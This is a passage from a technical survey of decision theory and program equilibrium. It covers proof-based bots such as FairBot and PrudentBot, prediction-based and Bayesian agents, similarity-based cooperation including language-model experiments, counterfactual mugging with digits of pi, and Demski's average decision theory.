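Agents don't have to guess at the link if they can inspect the opponent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that receive each other's source code before playing a single round. Several earlier authors had proposed the simplest such program, CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs in a trivial detail of notation.

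Simulating the opponent is more flexible, but if both players do it, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. FairBot instead searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

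When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines which one occurs. It applies to formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.

Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so S is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S, and both FairBots cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to Slepnev. The proof doesn't require the two programs to be identical. A FairBot written in another programming language, or even one that uses somewhat different axioms, will cooperate too.

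FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely take 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

1. The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates, and ruling out such a proof requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything.

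The row program receives these payoffs:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the last column, CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but CooperateBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. No function of the player's action can return both payoffs, so asymptotic decision theory can't describe PrudentBot as an opponent using a 2018 embedder. The game is also unfair under the definition that requires agents who take the same action to get the same payoff. PrudentBot's move depends on what the player would do against a third party. Barasz and colleagues show that a program that acts only on what it can prove about its opponent's moves must consider a third party if it is to cooperate with FairBot but not with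 CooperateBot. They also found obstacles to some natural definitions of optimality for such programs.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two DupocBots cooperate if the limit is large enough, although one might expect them to defect, because a proof about a program that searches for proofs about a program that searches for proofs seems to need unlimited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds this theory in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. Some outcomes still depend on open questions about proof length, and for those the Lean theorem states the dependence explicitly.

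They also weakened the assumption that each program sees the other's exact code. Instead, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more precise information increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged under the replicator dynamic.

Code-reading has worked less well in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), in a 2013 tournament where arbitrary programs received each other's source code, analysing the code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A follow-up tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead. FairBot's guarantees hold for opponents whose behaviour is provable, which is not true of most programs that people write in a hurry.

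### Predictions in place of proofs

Logical inductors assign probabilities without requiring proofs, so agents that rely on them can't use Löb's theorem in this way. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes the closest substitute, NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent.

NicerBot is the third opponent introduced at the start of this game, with a small amount ε added to its probability of cooperating. Without ε, two such players could settle on any probability of cooperation. For example, if each expects the other to cooperate 40% of the time, each cooperates 40% of the time, and both expectations are correct. With ε, each player cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other to, so the only stable outcome is that both always cooperate.

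The same ε weakens NicerBot in other ways. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and averages 1 − ε, so DefectBot exploits it slightly. NicerBot is also not a best reply to itself, because a player who cooperates with probability 1 − ε still gets certain cooperation from it and averages 3 + ε, more than the 3 another NicerBot would get. The post adds that nobody has found an obvious way to turn NicerBot into something like PrudentBot, and that it doesn't look like the product of a general decision theory.

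The post's alternative gives each player a sample prediction as a string of letters. The first letter is the opponent's predicted move, the second is the move that the opponent's own prediction showed the player making, and each later letter goes one level deeper. ProbabilisticFairBot outputs the first letter, or C if the string is empty. To find out how two players fare, one starts with an empty string and has the players respond in turn, adding each response to the front of the string. Two ProbabilisticFairBots generate C forever. ProbabilisticPrudentBot, a more elaborate program, reads several letters. It defects twice against itself before settling into cooperation, and it settles on defecting against CooperateBot.

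The starting rule leads to mutual cooperation for ProbabilisticFairBot, as Löb's theorem does for FairBot. The predictions would be just as accurate if both players always defected, but ProbabilisticFairBot plays C on the empty string.

A commenter doubted that real agents could use the scheme. The game includes no prediction device, so the agents would have to compute the limits of these strings themselves, and for some players those limits are not computable. They would also have to guard against an opponent that behaves like ProbabilisticFairBot on finite strings but defects on infinite ones. That would require each agent to have a proof that the other follows the scheme, and agents that can prove this about each other could just use the proof to cooperate directly.

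### Bayesian agents that may be facing a copy

An agent can also learn the link from play. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies "embedded Bayesian agents", which hold beliefs about their own future actions as well as about everything else. An agent's own move can therefore be evidence about its opponent's, and the agent takes this evidence into account, as evidential decision theory recommends.

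In the main example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma round after round and care only about the current round, much as in an asymptotic decision problem. Neither knows that the other is identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the opponent being a copy of itself and probability 1 − α to the opponent's policy being an independent draw from a large pool.

Unless α is large from the outset, both agents begin by defecting, and both see that their moves keep matching. Let m_k be the probability that a policy from the pool would defect k times in a row against a defector. The probability of k rounds of mutual defection is m_k if the players are copies, since only one policy has to behave this way, and m_k² if they are independent, since two policies do. The evidence therefore favours the copy hypothesis by a factor of 1/m_k, which grows as further rounds of defection rule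 out more policies.

Meulemans and colleagues show that the agents defect until the first round at which

```
α  >  m_k / (1 + m_k)
```

and then cooperate forever. The condition is equivalent to saying that a copy has become more likely than not. That threshold suits a game in which the opponent's cooperation is worth twice what a player gains by defecting. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the link equals the agent's current probability that the opponent is a copy, so a probability of one third would be enough.

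The agents may never get enough evidence to cooperate. Some policies in the pool defect forever against a defector, so m_k never falls below their total probability, m_∞. If α is at or below m_∞ / (1 + m_∞), the two agents defect forever, even though they are identical. For example, if such policies make up a tenth of the pool, α has to exceed about 9% for the agents to cooperate, or about 5% with the payoffs used here. An agent with a lower α isn't miscalculating, because it would also expect mutual defection from two unrelated defectors.

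The prior therefore determines whether the agent cooperates or defects permanently. Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to defend a large α, since describing a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as much information as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take seriously, before seeing any evidence, the possibility that the opponent is a copy, but only for someone who accepts description length as a guide to probability.

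They also prove a general theorem for repeated games. If an agent's hypotheses include the truth and rule out no action in advance, its play approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Mutual cooperation between twins in a single round is one such equilibrium. Each twin believes that the other cooperates if and only if it cooperates itself, and since both cooperate, neither tests its belief about what the other would do if it defected.

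That leaves room for other untested beliefs. A twin that always cooperates could also believe that the other would go on cooperating if it defected. It would then defect, and cooperation would end. Meulemans and colleagues define the belief about the untaken action as the limit of beliefs that give both actions some chance, an idea close to the one Taylor used for five-and-ten. In the twin example, they choose a sequence of beliefs in which the two players always make the same move, and this choice produces the cooperation. It has the same effect as putting the copy embedder on ADT's list and leaving the delusion embedder off.

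Agents that treat their own policy as separate from the opponent's don't reach this equilibrium in the repeated game. If they satisfy the same conditions, they converge to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which is mutual defection because they care only about the current round. In a more general setting, though, such an agent can learn to cooperate with its twin if its hypotheses include an environment that copies its moves. It then wrongly believes that its move causes the twin's move, and its observations never contradict this because the two moves always match.

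### Agents that know how similar they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player sees only a single number that measures how different the two players' policies are, which is much less information than a full program. In the simplest example, with the same payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the number is at or below it. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

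If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 1 − x, the measured distance also rises by x, so that player defects with probability 2x and gains 2x. The opponent's threshold is unchanged, but the greater distance makes it defect with probability x, and the first player loses 3x as a result. The change loses the first player x overall, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Lowering the threshold is unprofitable whenever the opponent defects more than a third as often as the player does, and here it defects half as often.

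The player's choice of policy causes a change in the number that the opponent sees, so this argument does not rely on evidential reasoning. Cooperation depends on a trustworthy signal and on players who choose their policies before the signal arrives. The paper proves that, with the right measure of difference, such signals can support any outcome that gives each player at least the worst payoff an opponent could force on it. That covers as many outcomes as full access to source code does.

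Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, and ordinary learning usually leads to it. The experiments trained two neural networks in turn, each to respond as well as possible to the other, in a version of the game with many more actions. From random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. A randomly initialised network doesn't cooperate more with similar opponents, so its opponent gains nothing by being similar. Pretraining each network to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random policies led to equilibria with partial cooperation instead.

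Language models respond to a similarity score without any such training. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they would play a single prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with a given similarity to them. They varied the similarity from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and sampled each decision ten times.

| Model | Response to the similarity score |
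|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, always cooperate at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most often, 70% of the time, at a score of 80%, and not at all at the highest scores |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

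In their written reasoning, many models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same move, and calculated an expected payoff from it. The result depends on what the opponent does the rest of the time, and the models most often assumed that it would defect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a score of b, the expected payoff is then 3b for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when b is above one third. A few responses assumed that the opponent would otherwise make the opposite move, which raises the threshold to two thirds. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the opponent's move as beyond its influence, as causal decision theory does, and defected even at a score of 100%.

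Kundu and colleagues base an equilibrium concept on the more common assumption. A player who considers changing its strategy assumes that the opponent will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0 the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 both players must choose whatever is best for two exact copies. For the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least one third.

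The models cooperate because they treat the score as evidence that their moves are linked, whether or not it is. Gemini, Grok and Qwen often cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were pure noise. It made little difference which data Kundu and colleagues used to compute the score. A personality test score, for example, is weak evidence that two models will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma, and a model that cooperates because of it gets 0 if the other defects.

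### Learners in a mixed pool

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without telling the agents anything about their opponents. Their agents are small neural networks that read the history of a game and choose the next move. Each game lasts 100 rounds. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

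During training, each learner plays half of its games against another learner and half against simple random opponents. Each random opponent is defined by its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learner has to work out what it is facing from the moves alone. Weis and colleagues tried a standard form of reinforcement learning and a method in which the network predicts how the game will continue after each move and shifts its choices towards the moves with better predicted results. Both methods led to cooperation between learners over ten runs with different random seeds.

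Learners ended in mutual defection in both control experiments. In the first, they trained only against each other. In the second, they trained in the mixed pool but received the opponent's identity at the start of each game.

The explanation that Weis and colleagues give has three steps, and they tested each separately:

1. An agent trained against random opponents learns to identify its opponent during a game and to adapt to it.
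2. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learns to exploit this adaptability. It steers the first agent into cooperating more than it does itself, which Weis and colleagues call extortion.
3. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and further training strengthens the effect until both cooperate.

An agent that knows its opponent's identity from the start does not need to adapt during the game, so its opponent cannot steer it and the first step of the chain fails. The third step is also less reliable than the others. With the standard training method, the extorting agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

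A learner cooperates here because its opponent will respond in later rounds of the same game, not because the two are similar. It gives up a point now because its training rewards its total over all 100 rounds. Embedded Bayesian agents with no interest in later rounds can cooperate only if they suspect that they are facing a copy. The same holds for LIDT and ADT, which choose each action only for its payoff in the current round. They gain nothing by steering an opponent, so they would not learn extortion from a mixed pool, however long they played.

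## Problems whose best answer changes from round to round

In most of the games so far, an agent could do as well as possible by repeating one action forever. In the problems below, the action with the highest payoff depends on a fact that changes from round to round, such as the next bit of a sequence or a digit of pi. Taking that action in every round can then earn less than following the strategy with the highest average payoff.

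### Predicting a sequence of bits

Suppose the agent has to guess the next bit of a sequence that repeats 0, 1, 1, 0 forever. It gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If b_t is the bit at round t, the embedder is:

```
E_t(a) = Ind(a = b_t)
```

The problem is easy, but the convergence conditions of the 2016 version of ADT exclude it.

The 2018 argmax agent's average approaches 1 even if its list contains only "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", each of which averages 0.5. It re-estimates their payoffs every round, so once its inductor has learned the pattern, it copies whichever strategy is right that round. LIDT learns the pattern too, and loses only on its exploring rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues designed their theory for changing problems, including bets on digits of pi. Their agent also averages 1 here in the limit, because it can easily work out which guess will be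 right.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Judging each round separately works well for bits, but it leads ADT to refuse a profitable deal in counterfactual mugging. In round t of this version, the predictor Omega looks at digit t of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

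| Strategy | Digit even | Digit odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay when asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages assume that even and odd digits are equally common in the long run, as they appear to be.

ADT refuses to pay, as it does when Omega tosses a coin. Omega asks only when the digit is even, so an agent that is asked knows the digit is even, and paying would just lose it 100 dollars in the current round. LIDT refuses for the same reason. Omega foresees both refusals and gives neither agent anything when the digit is odd.

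ADT still doesn't pay if the embedder takes whole strategies instead of actions. When the digit is odd, "always pay" earns 10,000 dollars, so ADT copies that strategy. But Omega asks for money only in the other rounds, and in those ADT copies "never pay".

In agent simulates predictor, an agent that takes one box itself receives the million. An agent that pays Omega gets nothing back in that round, and its decision cannot change whether the digit is even or odd. The argument for paying is that, before it knew the digit, the agent would have wanted to be the kind of agent that pays, because that was worth 4,950 dollars on average.

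It is also hard to define what Omega predicts, because an odd digit could not have been even in the way that a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. Omega could run the agent's program and tell it that the digit is even. An agent able to check the digit could then pay only when it had been told something false. It would collect 10,000 dollars in every odd round, never pay real money, and average 5,000 dollars per round. The table leaves out such strategies.

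### The hidden bit

Garrabrant describes a related problem that uses random bits in place of digits. The agent again takes 5 or 10. It knows a bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets up to 100 extra, depending on how confident the predictor is that the agent would take the 5 if the bit were 0:

```
U_n = ( A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0) ) / 1000
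```

Q_n is the predictor's own logical inductor, which is much more powerful than the agent's but learns each bit much later. The bits are the truth values of sentences that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, so no amount of computing reveals them early. Garrabrant also stipulates that Q_n is exactly right about what the agent would do if the bit were different.

The agent has four possible policies. Leaving out the division by 1,000, they earn:

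| Takes if bit is 0 | Takes if bit is 1 | Payoff if 0 | Payoff if 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

LIDT ends up taking the 10 almost every time. When the bit is 1, it has no control over what it would have done with a 0. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't affect its payoff, so it has no reason to take the 5. The predictor here can foresee the rounds in which LIDT explores, so a weak predictor isn't the cause of this behavior.

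An agent that didn't know the bit would do better, because it would learn that it averages 55 by taking the 5 and only 10 by taking the 10. LIDT knows the bit and therefore averages 45 less per round. If LIDT could bind itself before learning the bit, it would commit to taking the 5 whenever the bit is 0. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, because the agent would prefer to replace its own decision procedure.

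He considers the problem common in ordinary life and gives poker and keeping secrets as examples. Someone who refuses to discuss a subject even when they have nothing to hide suffers a small social penalty, but their refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. Acting the same in both cases corresponds to the third row of the table. The last row does slightly better because this predictor only predicts what the agent would do if the bit were 0.

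With ordinary probabilities, updateless decision theory (UDT) uses its prior, the probabilities it had before seeing the hidden bit, to choose an action for each value of the bit. A logical inductor has no comparable prior. Researchers hoped that a universal inductor, a variant that starts without being shown any theorems, could supply one. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this approach fails for digits of pi. A string that matches pi throughout has a much simpler description than one that starts like pi and later departs from it. A powerful universal inductor therefore gives a high probability to the true value of a late digit, even if it hasn't been given the axioms of arithmetic.

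### Average decision theory

Demski's average decision theory, from *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, pays Omega without needing a prior. It has a finite list of strategies and a margin ε. Let V_n(B) be the average payoff that, by the axioms it trusts, the agent would have received over the first n rounds if it had followed strategy B throughout. At round n, an agent that is currently using strategy X applies this rule:

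```
switch to Y   if  V_{n−1}(Y)  >  V_{n−1}(X) + ε
keep X        otherwise
```

The rule leaves out round n because that round's payoff usually depends on what the agent is about to do. If even the earlier rounds are too hard to compute, the agent can use a logical inductor's estimates of the averages instead.

The first ten decimals of pi are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5. Suppose the agent starts with "never pay", and the margin is 50 dollars. In round 1 the digit is odd and the agent gets nothing, although it would have received 10,000 dollars with "always pay". It therefore switches to "always pay" in round 2, when Omega asks for 100 dollars, and it pays. Over the ten rounds it pays three times, receives six prizes and ends up with 59,700 dollars.

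The agent knows that the digit in round 2 is even, but it pays because the average also includes rounds in which the digit is odd. A commenter on the post suggested that averaging introduces artificial uncertainty about mathematical facts. Demski thought averaging was more like the agent pretending not to know which problem in the sequence it faced.

The rule also solves the hidden-bit problem if the list includes "take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1", since that strategy has the highest average.

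Bit prediction shows the drawback of judging strategies by their averages. If the list of strategies contains only "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", an agent using average decision theory eventually settles on one and averages 0.5, whereas the argmax agent gets almost 1 from the same list. To do as well, the first agent would need its list to include the whole pattern, or a strategy such as "guess whichever bit the inductor considers likelier".

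The agent's accuracy also depends on the margin ε. With ε at zero and those two constant strategies, an agent that starts with "always guess 0" gets the first bit right and every later one wrong. The strategies take turns leading by one correct guess, and the agent always switches to a strategy just as it starts to fail. With ε at 0.1, a lead of one guess is too small to make the agent switch after ten rounds, so it keeps its strategy and is right half the time.

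### Tail-dependence and the theorem

Average decision theory has a guarantee for problems that are tail-dependent. A problem is tail-dependent if, whenever two strategies act alike from some round onwards and the average payoff of one has a limit, the average payoff of the other has the same limit. Early mistakes can affect later rounds, but their effect on the average must shrink to zero over time.

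Every sequence of separate problems meets this condition, because each action affects only its own round's payoff. Some sequences with links between rounds also meet it. One is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that predicts the agent will repeat its last choice, since no choice affects payoffs beyond the next round. "Always take one box" averages $1,000,000 in the limit and "always take both" averages $1,000, so average decision theory recommends taking one box, whereas ADT would recommend taking both. Demski suggests that the agent should treat any such link between rounds as an interaction with another version of itself.

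By the theorem, if the sequence is tail-dependent and the average payoff of every listed strategy has a limit, then the agent's average payoff also has a limit. That limit is at most ε below the limit for the best strategy on the list.

The proof first shows that the agent eventually stops switching. Since the averages converge and the list is finite, after some round each average varies by less than ε/2. The agent may still switch after that, but only to a strategy that leads by more than ε. The averages no longer move enough for it to return to a strategy it has left, so it runs out of strategies to switch to.

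From then on the agent follows one strategy, X. By tail-dependence, the agent's average has the same limit as X's. No other strategy's average can have a limit more than ε higher, because that strategy would eventually lead by more than ε and the agent would switch to it.

This guarantee covers bit prediction, which the 2016 conditions excluded. The guesses of "repeat 0, 1, 1, 0" and the payoffs of "always guess 0" never converge, but their averages do.

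The guarantee fails if one early choice permanently affects later payoffs. Suppose that paying one dollar in round 1 brings ten dollars in every later round, and that the agent can pay only in round 1. An agent that starts with "never pay" soon calculates that "pay in round 1" has the higher average. It switches, but the two strategies prescribe the same actions after round 1, so it gets nothing in any later round. Demski also doubted that anyone could remove the margin or the restriction to a finite list.

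### The choice of sequence

An agent using average decision theory can respond differently to the same request from Omega if the request belongs to a different sequence, even though the agent's situation when asked for money is the same. If the sequence contains only the rounds in which the digit is even, "always pay" loses 100 dollars every time and "never pay" loses nothing, so the agent refuses.

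One could reply that this describes a different Omega, one that only plays when it stands to gain. But the agent might face a single request and have to decide which sequence the request belongs to. If Omega asks for money in a fraction r of the rounds, paying earns an average of 10,000 − 10,100r dollars per round, so refusing does better only if r is above about 99%. The sequence of even digits meets this condition because Omega asks for money in every round.

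Demski considered requiring good behaviour on many sequences at once, which he thought might be possible if no sequence contains another. In counterfactual mugging, however, the sequence of all digits contains the sequence of even digits, and the two call for opposite decisions.

He compared the sequence to the prior in UDT, since each determines the range of possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggested choosing the broader sequence when there is no reason to do otherwise, but did not expect anyone to find a sequence that suits every problem. He also wondered whether he was uneasy about an arbitrary sequence mainly because he was more used to an arbitrary prior.

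An arbitrary prior can cause just as much trouble. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a case in which Omega returns every week and uses the same coin toss each time. A UDT agent whose prior gives the coin even odds pays 100 dollars a week forever, for the sake of a world in which the coin landed the other way. This also happens if Omega keeps using the same digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin toss. An agent using average decision theory would stop paying, because paying has lost money in every round so far.

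UDT can also refuse to pay because of an irrelevant possibility in its prior. Suppose it initially assigned a 50% chance to living in a world where lizards richly reward agents for not being updateless. It would then refuse to pay Omega even after learning that it lives on Earth, in order to earn the lizards' reward. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior is likely to contain possibilities like this one. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto gives a similar reason for expecting updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments.

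*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which the agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that time slowly moves forward. At week 100, for example, the agent might use its beliefs from week 50. It would then refuse to pay for a coin that landed in week 1, but could still pay for one that Omega tossed this week. The post does not endorse this as a requirement of rationality, and leaves open when ordinary UDT would satisfy it.

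### Choosing early and acting later

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses limits on computation to create a similar delay. At round n, its agent chooses a policy using prices from an earlier stage of the inductor, f(n), and then acts on prices from stage n. If the digit of pi is too hard to compute by stage f(n), its price at that stage is close to one half. "Pay when asked" then has an expected value of 4,950 dollars, so the agent chooses that policy and still pays after learning that the digit is even.

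The hidden bit is easier for this agent, because the inductor receives the bit only at stage n and can't compute it earlier. Any earlier stage works, as long as the inductor's other beliefs are sensible at that stage.

With digits of pi, it matters how fast f grows. If f(n) is the square root of n, then at round 1,000,000 the agent chooses its policy at stage 1,000 and refuses to pay if it can compute the digit by then. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses at about stage 20. It will then pay even when the digit is much easier to compute, but an inductor at stage 20 has learned very little about anything else. Demski regarded this as a trade-off, because an agent that treats easy mathematical facts as uncertain also has to take some absurd possibilities seriously.

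He considered this approach better than average decision theory because it doesn't require placing the problem in an arbitrary sequence. The sequence may still matter, though. If the digit is even in every round, an early inductor can learn this from the pattern without computing the digits. It would then expect that paying would lose 100 dollars, so it would refuse.

Commenters proposed two ways to avoid having to choose f. The first was to look for muggings at the very start and decide immediately how to respond, but Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. The second was to add stages, so that a very early stage decides how to use a later one, which in turn decides how to use the last. Another commenter answered that extra stages protect better against learning too much but leave the first decision to an even less informed version of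 the agent.
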